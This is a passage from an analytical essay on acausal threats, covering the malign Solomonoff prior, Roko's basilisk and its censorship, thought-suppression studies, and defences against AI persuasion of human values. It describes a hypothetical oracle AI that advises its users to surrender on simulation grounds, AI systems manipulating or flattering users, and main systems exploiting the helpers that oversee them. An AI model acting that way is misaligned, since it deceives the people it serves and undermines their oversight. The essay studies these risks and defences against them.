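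4. Predict the next bit by a weighted vote of the programs.

No real computer can do all this, but many researchers regard it as an ideal version of the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. The weights in step 3 are its prior, or starting distribution over hypotheses. A malign prior gives much of that weight to hypotheses run by agents who want to manipulate the reasoner.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains how this could happen with two imaginary universes, Predictoria and Adversaria. People in Predictoria use Solomonoff induction to make an important decision. Adversaria has simple laws, so a short program can describe it.

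1. Intelligent life evolves in Adversaria, and it wants to influence other universes.
2. It runs many simulations of decision-makers in places like Predictoria.
3. A program that runs Adversaria and reports what one of these simulated decision-makers sees will match the real Predictoria's data so far, so it gets a vote.
4. Just after an important decision, Adversaria changes what the simulated decision-maker sees.
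5. Predictoria's forecast includes those changes. If enough weight is on such programs, Adversaria can make one option look better than it is.

Predictoria's people never receive a signal. Their own predictor works out what Adversaria would do.

The argument depends on how long the programs are. The honest program specifies Predictoria's physics, its starting conditions, and the predictor's location. The manipulative program specifies Adversaria's physics, its starting conditions, and one of its simulations. Wei Dai, whom the post quotes, thinks the two could be about the same length, because Adversaria's technology arises from its physics and the program doesn't have to describe it separately. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, the manipulative programs would together outweigh the honest one by more than 900 to one, even if each were 30 bits longer and so had only about a billionth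 of its weight.

### Attack or correct reasoning

*Changing my mind* describes its author's former view that none of this was an attack. On that view, if the best method of prediction gives serious weight to a simulation, people should too. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues similarly that if you think aliens have probably made copies of you that will have strange experiences, it is rational to consider that you may not be on Earth.

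The author partly changed position at a conference, after conversations with Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant and particularly Sam Eisenstat. Solomonoff induction does not assume that a computer is running it, so under its prior the data could as easily have come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The honest program therefore needs some of its length to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a thinking being. The Adversaria program avoids most of this extra length, because Adversaria's inhabitants simulate only thinking beings who make decisions.

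Humans already know that anything making predictions about the universe is part of it, so they have no reason to give Adversaria this advantage. The author compares the argument to telling someone that because she could have been a rock, a thinking creator must have made her, and she should find out what that creator wants.

The advantage may also be small, and the author can't tell whether it outweighs the added complexity of describing Adversaria's physics. Adversaria must be simple, develop life fairly early, and have a lot of computing power to spare, and its inhabitants must care deeply about universes they can never visit. They may also have to coordinate with rivals that want different things. Each important moment that passes without interference is some evidence that Predictoria is real, although Dai replies that the simulators could keep restarting their simulations from Predictoria's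 latest state. The author thinks the argument is logically sound enough to take seriously, but guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

### An oracle that trusts the odds

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* presents an argument that does not use program lengths. In its example, humanity must decide whether to fight an alien neighbour or give in to its territorial demands. People ask an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, how likely their president is to approve of each choice ten years later.

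War is the better choice by any normal calculation, because the humans would win and the demands are unjust. But the oracle reasons that short simulations of an oracle at such a moment would take little compute, so there may be millions of them for every real case. It concludes that it is probably in one. It also guesses that the simulators' values are closer to the aliens' than to ours, so they would show it a president who disapproves after a war and approves after a surrender. The oracle therefore tells the humans that the president will be happier if they surrender.

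A farmer who loses his home to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to fool an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good point if the farmer existed, but it thinks the simulation contains only itself and the sentence it has just heard. The farmer has much better evidence than the oracle does that the world is real.

The author thinks the humans made a bigger mistake by asking for a probability at all. The future of whole planets depends on the oracle's advice if it is in the real universe, but almost nothing does if it is in a simulation that uses little computing power. They should have asked which choice would have the best consequences, weighted by how much each possibility matters.

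The author follows this advice, in a passage that carries a warning for readers whom thought experiments make anxious. The author believes they are probably in a simulation while writing about simulations, and sees a decent chance that a message from the simulators will appear in the sky afterwards. But they would turn down a $100 bet that the message will appear, because the winnings would be worth very little in a small simulation. The author acts almost exactly as if the world were real and advises readers not to change anything in their lives because of the argument.

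### When the stakes outweigh the odds

Some invented numbers show how much protection this gives. Suppose the nurse is certain that there are 999 simulated copies of her besides the original. By Elga's principle, her chance of being the original is 0.001. If the original does what she would normally do, the result is worth 1,000,000. The simulator rewards each copy if she does what it wants instead. All thousand reason alike, so they will all make the same choice.

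| Reward for each copy | Total if all act as the original | Total if all comply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 9,990 |
| 1,001 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,990,000 |

At a reward of 10, the nurse should act as if she were the original, even though she is 99.9% sure she isn't. Raising the reward to 10,000 makes complying worth almost ten times as much as refusing. The simulator could also make complying the better choice by keeping the reward at 10 and creating more than 100,000 copies.

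If the copies exist and the simulator really provides the promised reward, the nurse hasn't made a mistake by complying at 10,000. The oracle story's author calls this "a fair deal" in a comment, because the simulators are offering something of value and not just distorting a prediction. But the nurse doesn't know whether any copies exist.

Let c again be her credence in the story. If she adds up the results for everyone who reasons as she does, complying is better when:

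c × 999 × 10,000 > 1,000,000

She should then comply if c is above about 0.10. But if she considers only what she herself can expect, complying is better when:

0.999c × 10,000 > (1 − 0.999c) × 1,000,000

In that case she should comply only if c is above about 0.99. The thresholds are so far apart because, if the story is true, there are 999 rewards when she counts everybody's, but she can collect only one herself.

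A simulator, or a person claiming to speak for one, can lower both thresholds by promising a larger reward. If the promised reward were a trillion, the nurse would have to comply at a credence of about one in a billion if she counted everybody, and about one in a million if she counted only herself. Weighing the stakes stops her from acting on a high probability when little depends on it, but it leaves her open to Pascal's mugging.

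A commenter on the oracle story points out that anybody could repeatedly mug an agent that reasoned this way until it had nothing left. Real people won't hand over even $5. The commenter also sees no logical case for paying, because without evidence, compliance might bring as much punishment as reward. The author disagrees. Whatever else simulators want, they would all benefit if people handed power to an AI that worked out what simulators value and then served them, so the possibilities may not cancel out. That would matter to a government deciding how to use a superintelligence, but it gives the nurse nothing to do. If a man tells her that the simulators would like her to send him money, she learns only that he wants it.

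### What each defence costs

Weighing stakes requires some idea of which outcomes matter. *Some problems with making induction benign* warns that attackers could exploit an AI's mistakes about this. Aliens could do this without simulations, by turning real planets into "zoos" that looked like Earth. If the AI overvalued some region of space, they could give the zoos access to that region, and the AI would count its decisions there as important. A commenter thinks an AI with the right values would need no separate measure of importance, but adds that if the AI learned those values by observing a human teacher, attackers could distort its predictions about the teacher.

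If the nurse weighs stakes and is in fact a copy in a small simulation, she loses only the small reward the simulators offered. She would know this defence was failing if her estimate of what they could give her kept rising while her evidence about them stayed the same.

She could also bound her utilities, which means limiting how much any outcome can count in her calculations. The limit should apply to the copies' total reward, because the simulator can get around a limit on each copy's reward by adding copies. If nothing can count for more than 100,000,000, complying is worth at most c × 100,000,000, so she should act as the original whenever c is below 0.01. A character in a dialogue by Weatherson gives another reason for a limit. If someone has unbounded utilities and leaves infinitely many possibilities open, a trickster can offer her a series of bets that she will accept and that together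 guarantee a loss.

The drawback of a limit is that it would make her indifferent to anything beyond it. If saving a billion people reached the maximum, she would see no reason to save two billion. A limit low enough to defeat every mugger might also stop her from caring properly about a pandemic.

Another defence is to believe a promise less the more it offers. Liars have a reason to make large promises, and can make them as easily as small ones. Suppose the nurse never gives a promise of total value T a credence above 1,000/T. She could give a promise of 10,000 a credence of 0.1, but a promise of a billion no more than one in a million. The expected value of complying would then never exceed 1,000.

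This rule would badly mislead the nurse if she applied it to every claim. She would have to treat a researcher who reported that a vaccine could save ten million lives as a thousand times less credible than one who reported ten thousand, even if their trials were equally good. She should therefore apply the discount only to promises she can't check. If she notices herself dismissing well-supported news because the numbers are large, she is applying it too widely.

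She could instead decide, before hearing any particular argument, that she will always act as the original. Like a policy of refusing threats, this removes the motive for the attack. If the Philosophy Defense Force had known that Dr. Evil would never surrender, it would have had no reason to make a duplicate. A commenter on *Changing my mind* expects simulators to leave such reasoners alone. Another replies that a malign hypothesis seems like an ordinary belief about the world from the inside, and that an agent can't ignore its own beliefs when choosing actions.

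That reply is convincing for an AI that makes all its predictions from a single prior. The nurse has an easier task, because she can usually remember that a belief came from an essay about simulations. But if she chooses the policy with the best total result for everyone who reasons as she does, she is back to the calculation in which a credence of 0.10 was enough to make her comply. A flat rule of refusing avoids this, though it also means turning down a fair deal if a simulator ever offers one. She would be abandoning the rule if she began to ask how large a reward would justify an exception.

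The nurse's best defence is probably to ask for evidence that the copies exist. Dr. Evil had the word of an organisation that never lies. For the nurse, comparable evidence might be a working technology for copying human brains and a record that someone had used it on hers.

The oracle story's author would object that the nurse already has some evidence that she is in a simulation. If the world is as it appears, people will probably be able to run many simulations one day and may well do so, which suggests that we are in one now. The author considers this argument fairly strong. One commenter answers that living in a simulation is compatible with anything we might observe, so we learn nothing about our universe from the idea. The nurse doesn't have to settle this dispute, because even if she is in a simulation, she needs further evidence that the simulator will reward a particular action.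 The author admits that claims about simulators' purposes are "pretty speculative".

If she insists on evidence, she can't be right in a simulation whose creator has hidden it. She would also have to be careful about what she accepted as evidence, because the defence would fail if she began to treat an odd coincidence or a vivid dream like a record of a brain scan.

An AI may not be able to protect itself in this way, because anyone who has its source code can run copies of it. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) analyses two AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Before the agents choose, a device shows them a simulation of themselves in the same situation. The simulated agents first watch a simulation too, and so on. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device does not run another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. At 1%, there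 are on average 99 simulated pairs for each real pair.

Only the real pair's choices count, but no agent can tell whether it is real. If an agent defects and turns out to be in a simulation, the agents watching will see it and can defect in response. This makes cooperation stable, much as it can be in a repeated game. The same uncertainty lets one agent extort another, for instance by demanding that the other accept being cheated whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten.

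Kovarik and colleagues distinguish this from the question of whether humans live in a simulation. Their agents know that the device simulates them and wonder only which pair they are, so finding out would not change any of their other beliefs. A human who discovered she was in a simulation would have to change her whole picture of the world.

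## Whether avoiding the subject protects a person

An acausal threat can affect a person only through her own thinking, so the simplest defence might be not to think about it. Under Roko's argument, anyone who had never heard of it was exempt from the threat, and the nurse would have slept better if she had never read it.

She has read it, though, and her rule of refusing inferred threats already protects her savings. Avoiding the subject could still protect her attention if it lets her sleep.

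### Leaving a topic out of a mind

Arbital recommends that the first advanced AIs avoid the subject, unless their builders are extremely confident that the AIs are robust and share human values. According to Arbital, no known task requires an AI to think about distant superintelligences, except perhaps those of a "Sovereign", an AI that acts on its own judgement in the world at large. The builders of a more limited AI would therefore lose little if it never thought about aliens.

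Designing such an AI would be hard. An AI whose goal is accurate prediction has a reason to consider every possible cause of what it observes, and its builders would have to remove that incentive for one subject. They would also have to keep it from pursuing questions that an intelligent system would naturally consider, such as the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations in such a large and old universe. An AI that tried to solve this puzzle would soon be thinking about aliens and what they might have built.

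Nobody can redesign the nurse in this way. She can't delete what she has read, and she can't check that she is avoiding a subject without some idea of what it is. Before she read Roko's argument, she couldn't have decided to avoid it, because she didn't know it existed. Somebody else would have had to keep it from her, as LessWrong tried to do for its readers in 2010.

### The ban on LessWrong

Roko had written that one person at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was so worried by the idea that they had terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment, partly in capitals, which LessWrong reproduces in its history of the affair. He told readers not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only that could give the superintelligences a motive to follow through. He then deleted the post and all its replies and banned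 the subject. He wanted to spare people nightmares and avoid creating the motive, though he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking in such detail knew enough to do it.

Yudkowsky treated the post as a possible information hazard, which is true or plausible information whose spread can cause harm. The nickname "Roko's basilisk" comes from the same idea. In David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", a basilisk is an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. Yudkowsky later explained that he had thought Roko's scenario was obviously wrong but feared that some variant might work. He saw no reason to leave the post up, since readers had nothing to gain from any of the variants.

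The ban made the argument famous. Within months, an anonymous editor had written about it on RationalWiki, inferring from Yudkowsky's reaction that LessWrong's members believed it. The members couldn't discuss it on their own site, so RationalWiki remained the main source for several years. In 2014 Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and the webcomic xkcd mentioned it. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about the comic, one reader guessed that Yudkowsky's reaction had introduced perhaps a hundred more people to the argument, which was surely far too low after Slate and xkcd had covered it.

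The ban also provoked an ordinary threat. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a user called waitingforgodel describes promising to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001% whenever Yudkowsky censored a post, by emailing and phoning people to promote a law that would make an unfriendly AI more likely. A reader calculated that each deletion would kill about 6,790 people on average, and called the response insane. Waitingforgodel denied that this was blackmail and compared it to a fine for not wearing a seat belt. According to waitingforgodel, Yudkowsky thought the only correct answer was to ignore the threat, and he went on deleting posts.

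Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and should have made it absolutely clear that he didn't believe the argument. RationalWiki reports that he also called removing the post "a huge mistake". But he still defended the principle that people shouldn't publish ideas that might harm readers and can't help them.

*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a 2015 post announcing that the ban on discussing Roko's argument was no longer in effect, criticizes Yudkowsky's strategy whether or not the argument was dangerous. It argues that if someone might have fixed the argument's flaws, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If nobody could, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to handle real hazards carefully.

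This history doesn't show that suppression always fails. A commenter on the same post points out that nobody hears about censorship that works, and describes a technology forum on Reddit where a bot removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky, in contrast, publicly deleted a post people had already read. If he had quietly asked Roko to withdraw it, the argument might have stayed obscure.

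### What the ban did to readers

Several people described their reactions under waitingforgodel's post. One had not read Roko's argument, was pleased that Yudkowsky had censored it, and resented anyone who made them more likely to come across it. Another had looked it up out of nervousness and wished they hadn't. Others had read it and found it silly. People who comment on such a post aren't a representative sample, so we can't tell from these accounts how common each reaction was.

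The most informative account comes from a reader who saw the original post and didn't take it seriously. What the reader called "severe mental trauma" began only after they learned that Yudkowsky had censored the post and that other people were taking it so seriously. The reader still didn't think the argument worked, and blamed much of the distress on existing anxiety and depression, with isolation as the chief cause. They had reasonably treated the ban as evidence of danger, and a moderator who hides an idea to prevent fear gives that same evidence to everyone who notices.

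Yudkowsky's warning about "sufficient detail" had a similar drawback. Nobody has said how much detail is sufficient, so a frightened person can't be sure she has stayed below the limit. Years after the ban, a commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* who had spent about ten months on the subject was mainly worried that they had already thought about it in too much detail.

### What the moderators see

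Raemon, the LessWrong moderator who wrote that post, reports that about once a month a new user arrives worried about acausal threats. Other members used to explain why the threats don't work, but the newcomer would then ask about a special case they hadn't covered. In Raemon's experience, no explanation is ever really satisfying, because the person still wonders whether she has misunderstood something and is vulnerable after all.

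Raemon therefore distinguishes a threat in the world from a loop of anxiety. If the nurse faced a real threat she could act on, learning more would help her decide what to do. In a loop, worrying mostly leads to more worrying, and another explanation gives her something else to check. The commenter who had worried for ten months said this was exactly what had happened.

Raemon also offers an argument for dropping the subject. Either acausal threats are dangerous, in which case thinking about them is risky, or they aren't, in which case worrying is mostly a waste of time. This leaves out a possibility that Raemon lists elsewhere in the post, that the threats are real and a person can take practical steps against them. Dropping the subject is still good advice for the nurse, because she has already taken the one step that would help, which is to refuse. But if Wei Dai is right that the danger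 begins once advanced AI exists, somebody has to study the problem, and it can be someone who doesn't lose sleep over it.

The help Raemon suggests is mostly ordinary:

- Get enough sleep and food, see friends, and exercise, starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is a struggle.
- Find something else that is interesting to think about.
- Ask a friend for one or two serious conversations, preferably in person, with the aim of understanding the matter well enough to move on. The limit reassures friends who fear that the problem will never end.
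- See a therapist, or try a self-help book based on cognitive behavioural therapy.
- If the thoughts are persistent and intrusive, ask a psychiatrist about anxiety or depression. Raemon guesses that this is relevant in more than 30% of cases that last over a month.

A commenter adds that a therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to treat anxiety about it. Raemon calls all these suggestions first guesses and reports never having seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. But Raemon also knows about a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and get on with their lives calmly, so a person can understand the idea without being frightened by it.

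### Trying not to think of a white bear

Many people believe that trying not to think about something makes them think about it more. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues first tested this in 1987, using Dostoevsky's example of a white bear. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) describes the standard design. Two groups spend several minutes in a laboratory and signal whenever they think of a white bear. For part of that time, one group also tries not to think of it. Afterwards, both groups may think about anything. The group that tried to suppress the thought usually reports it less often than the other group while trying, but in many studies reports it more often afterwards, which psychologists call the rebound effect.

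Wegner's explanation involves two mental processes. One is an effortful search for other things to think about. The other is a nearly effortless, repeated check for the unwanted thought, which keeps that thought close to mind. When a person stops searching, or is too busy to continue, the checking goes on and the thought returns.

*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies to test this explanation. It compared people who were suppressing a thought with people who were concentrating on it. While suppressing the thought, the first group had it more often than the second only if they were also under mental load, such as stress, time pressure or a second task. The rebound afterwards appeared with or without a load.

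The rebound is well known, but the evidence for it is mixed. Niczyporuk notes that three meta-analyses, including Wang and colleagues', estimated it as small to medium. But it went in the opposite direction in 46% of the cases in Wang and colleagues' analysis and 18% in one of the others. Small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and when Wang and colleagues corrected for signs of this bias, the rebound was no longer statistically significant. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, also finds the results highly inconsistent, although psychologists accept the effect as fact.

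The instructions may be partly to blame. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* points out that Wegner told people to "try not to think of a white bear" without telling them how, so one person might try to block out every thought while another pictured a pink elephant or daydreamed about dinner.

Other experiments suggest that suppression can work. In the think/no-think procedure, people learn several dozen pairs of words. They then see the first word of some of the pairs and either recall the second or keep it out of mind. In a surprise test, they remember the suppressed words less well than words from pairs that weren't used in the second stage. Niczyporuk reports that researchers have repeated this result many times in healthy people, and that more practice at suppressing a word makes the forgetting stronger.

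*Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* tested people's own fears rather than unfrightening material such as words and bears. Participants practised not imagining some of the things they feared, and their more intense fears tended to lose more vividness than their milder ones. The correlation was 0.28, so intensity accounted for only about 8% of the variation. Three months later, the suppressed fears were still much less vivid than before, so there was no sign of a rebound. But the comparison fears had faded about as much by then, so the practice had no detectable lasting effect on how vivid the suppressed fears were or how well people remembered them.

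### What this means for "just don't think about it"

The advice to avoid the subject works better than its reputation suggests for someone who is rested and has something else to do. A nurse who thinks of Roko's argument on the way to work can turn her mind to her patients with little risk of making things worse. The advice is likely to fail at two in the morning, when she is tired and stressed and suppressing the thought takes effort she can't spare.

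Suppression is also probably harder for the nurse than it was in the experiments, because no one thinks a white bear is dangerous to think about. If she believes that thinking about a superintelligence puts her at risk, each return of the thought will seem to harm her again. One theory of the rebound, which Niczyporuk describes, is that people notice the forbidden thought coming back and conclude that they must want to think about it. The nurse could make a similar mistake and conclude that an argument must be important because it keeps coming back.

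A person can avoid reading about the subject without suppressing thoughts of it. Niczyporuk excludes this from the definition of thought suppression, so the laboratory results on suppression aren't evidence against it. When the thought comes anyway, she can let it come without working on it. For example, she might notice that she is thinking about the superintelligence again, leave the latest objection unanswered, and carry on with the washing-up.

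Therapists use a related method for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which distressing thoughts keep returning and people feel driven to relieve them with rituals. In exposure and response prevention, the patient faces the feared thought without performing the ritual. For someone afraid of acausal threats, the ritual may be searching for one more reassuring explanation. A commenter with the disorder on *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a blog post by an outside critic, wasn't worried by the argument but had become sick with worry over equally unlikely things, and could see the argument seriously harming a few people. Someone affected that way needs a clinician's help more than a better proof. The laboratory studies above don't show which method would help most, because none tested fear of an acausal threat and few looked at people with a diagnosis. *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*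 (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001) found no larger rebound in people with clinical diagnoses, but it drew on only a few studies.

### Secrecy or an open answer

A community that finds an alarming argument on its website can hide it or answer it. Yudkowsky's case for hiding it is strongest before anybody has noticed it, when silence does almost no harm. A rebuttal might help someone repair the argument, so he withheld some of his own objections. LessWrong quotes similar advice from a paper on information hazards: "in many cases, the best response is no response".

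Once an idea has spread, secrecy mostly silences the people who could explain what is wrong with it. LessWrong's members rejected Roko's argument almost at once, but for years a frightened person searching for it found RationalWiki's version instead. A reader of *Todays xkcd* proposed a single page that would explain, without jargon or sarcasm, the argument, why it fails and why Yudkowsky's reaction was a mistake. LessWrong's history of the affair, published in 2015, does much of this.

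Explaining the idea openly can't end every worry and may start a few. One commenter on waitingforgodel's post had seen mentions of the basilisk in old threads, grew extremely curious and asked what it was. Other members advised against finding out, and the commenter decided to leave it alone for now. A plain explanation would have satisfied this person's curiosity, probably without harm, but someone prone to obsessive worry might have been better off never seeing it.

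Answering Roko's argument openly is now better than suppressing it, because secrecy has already failed and there is good reason to think the threat doesn't work. A moderator can publish the answer where people who search for it will find it, without advertising it to everyone else. If someone keeps returning with new special cases, the moderator can stop debating and ask how they are sleeping. This rule wouldn't suit instructions for making nerve gas, because a rebuttal can't make a working recipe harmless.

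### Concern or captured attention

Raemon lists four reasons why a person might be thinking about acausal threats. The subject might deserve the attention, or she might enjoy it. She might have started with a frightening puzzle and fallen into an anxiety spiral that no longer has much to do with the answer. Or she might already have been anxious for another reason and attached the anxiety to this subject. Raemon thinks one of the last two reasons is more likely if the person is distressed, but warns that it is hard for her to tell.

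The strength of a person's fear doesn't settle whether they should avoid the subject, because people are sometimes right to be afraid. Raemon thinks AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century, and that a person should take that in, perhaps grieve, and then do whatever seems right. Another commenter objects that telling someone to move on fails to take the question seriously, and expects frightened readers to resent it. The same commenter suggests a fairer reason to stop. Many questions would matter enormously if anyone could make progress on them, but nobody knows how, so a person can set them aside without deciding that they are silly.

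Before she next looks something up, the nurse could write down what answer would satisfy her. If she finds that answer and feels no better by the following evening, more reading is unlikely to help. She could also ask what she would do differently if she learned more. Someone worried about a lump can book a scan, but the nurse already refuses inferred threats and would keep refusing them. Raemon compares the urge to keep investigating to the urge to text an ex at two in the morning, which is probably a good idea only once the urge has faded.

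If she avoids the subject, she might miss a new argument that matters. She can reduce that risk by asking a calm friend who follows the field to tell her if the advice changes. Avoidance would be failing if it spread, so that she stopped reading any news about AI or left the room when a colleague mentioned a chatbot. Another bad sign would be checking each evening whether she had managed not to think about the subject.

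## Protecting values from persuasive argument

An acausal attack on the nurse's values would reach her as an argument about how she ought to live, either in something she read or in her own thoughts. Avoiding one subject won't protect her from every such argument. Suppose she reads in an essay that a fair person would cooperate with every mind that reasons as she does, and that she therefore owes some loyalty to the goals of distant superintelligences. The essay contains no threat, so her rule about threats doesn't apply. If she accepts the conclusion, she will want different things and feel that she has learned something.

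She may even be right, as she may have been when her colleague persuaded her to give up meat. But she can't easily tell a sound argument from one that somebody picked because it converts people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a statement of values for training a language model. The statement permits influence only by legitimate means such as evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument. That excludes emotional manipulation, but a wrong argument can also seem well reasoned to everyone who checks it.

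### Dai's two problems

Dai uses the phrase "human safety problems" for weaknesses in people that resemble known weaknesses in AI systems, and he described two in a 2018 post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake. For example, changes to a photograph of a cat that are too slight for a person to see can make a classifier label it a lorry. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults.

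The first problem he raises is that well-meaning AI might corrupt people's values by accident. It could give them power or put them in new situations faster than they could develop morally to handle them. It could offer pleasures that part of them can't resist, like stronger versions of today's addictive games. An AI that tries thousands of options to find the one the nurse likes best is in effect searching for adversarial examples, because she may rate an option highest due to a flaw in her judgement. She might also ask it for the best moral argument it can find, and get one that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

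The second problem is deliberate manipulation. If many people own powerful AIs, each owner has a reason to use them to change other people's values, even when the others lose more than the owner gains. Dai thinks attacking is easier than defending, because an AI can learn to convert people by trial and error, checking only whether the target now agrees. An AI defending the target has no such simple test, because nobody knows how to separate manipulation from useful discussion.

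Agents with simple goals have a further advantage. Someone who wants only to glorify his god, and is certain of it, can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind. The nurse can't give that order, because she thinks some of her values may be mistaken and wants to hear why. Dai later argued that his own uncertainty about values also makes him more vulnerable to threats. If he knew that negative utilitarianism (roughly, the view that preventing suffering is all that matters) was false, a threat to torture simulated people would have less influence on him. He could refuse and spend the demanded resources on creating enough happy people to outweigh the harm.

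### Replies to Dai

One researcher answered that people can reason explicitly and should be able to notice when an argument is leading them toward an odd conclusion. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But he argued that both can be wrong in the same direction, citing Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where merely human persuaders had defeated this check. The researcher granted much of this but pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in settings very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they trained on.

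Another commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong if those values are the standard. Dai replied that a person's values probably make sense only in a limited range of situations and become more or less random outside it. He wouldn't want an AI to treat the random part as what the person really wants. He admitted that he had no exact definition and relied on examples, such as the difference between a value someone has held since childhood and one that appeared because a cosmic ray hit her brain.

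A third reply was that the problem is hopeless if people can never recognise the cases where their values misfire, and that they are already immune if they can. But some people recognise a mistake too late, or only with help. For example, a man who leaves a cult after ten years was able to recognise his error without being immune to it.

How much this matters is uncertain. In a later discussion with Dai, a researcher estimated about a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI persuasion would cause an existential catastrophe, and thought AI that doesn't do what its users intend was about 100 times as likely to cause one. The researcher called these numbers "very fake". Dai thought such AI was one to five times as likely as AI persuasion to cause a catastrophe of this kind. He has also asked for empirical evidence of how serious human safety problems are, so he doesn't regard his analogy with machine learning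 as proof.

### AI assistants as guards

Christiano was more hopeful about defence. In an online exchange with Dai, he imagined automated systems that would read most messages before he did and tell him what effect each was meant to have. He would ignore strangers, and people who wanted his attention would usually have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. An attacker would therefore have to pay even if Christiano noticed the attack only afterwards.

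If a message would lead a user to a false belief, the assistant would explain the likely error. If it contained a threat, the assistant would help the user follow the policy on threats that they had already chosen. For example, it might tell a nurse that the fourth paragraph of an essay contains a threat of punishment that nobody can verify, and that she decided in March not to act on such threats.

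Christiano argued that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. To pick a manipulative message, the attacker must predict that it will change the target's behaviour for reasons the target wouldn't endorse. An equally capable assistant can make the same prediction and warn the target.

Dai had in mind a subtler attack, in which the attacker's AI holds what looks like a normal conversation about ethics, perhaps over a very long period, and chooses every remark to bring the target closer to one conclusion. The argument may contain a false philosophical step that neither the target nor the assistant can find, because they would need to know which ways of reasoning reliably lead to true philosophical conclusions, and nobody has worked that out.

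In reply, Christiano supposed that the attacker drafts several natural remarks and sends whichever pushes the target hardest towards a conclusion X. The assistant can see that each remark pushes towards X. One such remark means little, but if honest remarks were equally likely to push towards or away from X, ten in a row towards X would happen by chance only once in 1,024 conversations. The assistant would become suspicious well before the end.

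But Christiano recognised that honest remarks also push towards X when X is well supported. Almost everything a doctor says about smoking, for example, counts against it. The attacker knows how one-sided his selection was because he has seen the drafts he discarded, but the assistant sees only what he sent. Christiano thought this gap would matter only when the right answer depends on things that other people know but the target and her assistant don't, or when the target wants to defer to a discussion that includes those people. Moral questions often meet these conditions, since people usually work them out together.

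Dai considered a different kind of guard, a filter that would learn what each of his friends might naturally say and flag anything unusual as a sign that an AI had manipulated them. He saw that this could stop people from changing their minds. A friend's own assistant might warn her that sending a new moral idea would make her more likely to be blocked. Which ideas spread would then depend on what the filters expected people to say. Christiano didn't favour this design either, and preferred to judge a message by its effects.

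The researcher who made the risk estimate suggested that an assistant could at least warn its user that a letter is one-sided and offer counterarguments. Dai answered that people can fall for bad counterarguments too. If every assistant replied to moral arguments with superhumanly persuasive objections, friends might stop sending each other such arguments.

Two papers on AI systems that check other AI systems give reasons to doubt that guard and attacker will be evenly matched. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) expects that a main system could often exploit the helper systems that oversee it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calculates how often a chain of overseers would succeed against a stronger system, measuring strength in chess-style Elo ratings. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the system was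 rated 400 points above the weakest overseer. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage scores about 91% of the available points.

The nurse's present situation is easier because a human or one of today's AIs wrote the essay, and a current assistant may well be able to find its weak points. Two papers from 2026, *AI Watchdog* and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, present interfaces for pointing out manipulation by language models.

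Such tools need a description of what to look for. *CogManip* (2026) gives rules for identifying 15 manipulation strategies. One is emotional blackmail, in which an AI uses guilt to pressure the user, for example by implying that innocent people will suffer if she doesn't do as it suggests. The rule for this strategy would catch many retellings of Roko's argument, but a guard that applied it carelessly would also flag a truthful appeal for famine relief. Some rules depend on the speaker's private reasoning. For instance, an AI counts as sycophantic if its hidden reasoning shows that it knows the user is wrong while it tells her she is right. A guard that reads only an essay can't apply that rule to the essay's author.

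An assistant acting as a guard would be failing if the nurse's views gradually came to match its own on questions where informed people disagree. She could check by asking a second assistant from another company, but assistants with similar training may overlook the same problems.

### Splitting a question so that nobody sees all of it

Christiano also proposed a way to protect whoever judges an argument without requiring anyone to recognise the attack. He calls the aim security amplification and explains it in *Universality and Security Amplification*. An attack here is a series of messages that makes a cooperative person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group she works with. Showing the argument to ten copies of her wouldn't help, because it would convince all ten. Christiano would instead combine many people, or AIs trained to imitate them, so that the group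 is harder to attack than any member.

It works roughly like this:

1. A question arrives that may contain an attack. Nobody reads it whole.
2. One person gets a short message with labels in place of the contents, such as "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?"
3. She breaks this into simpler questions and sends each to somebody else. Those people can split their questions again.
4. At the bottom, people answer questions too simple to split.
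5. The answers travel back up as short messages, and the group assembles them into a reply.

Christiano hopes that the simplest message able to subvert a person is more complicated than any message she receives. A group of such people could then be treated as one careful individual, and a larger group could be built out of such groups. Attacks would become harder to find at each stage.

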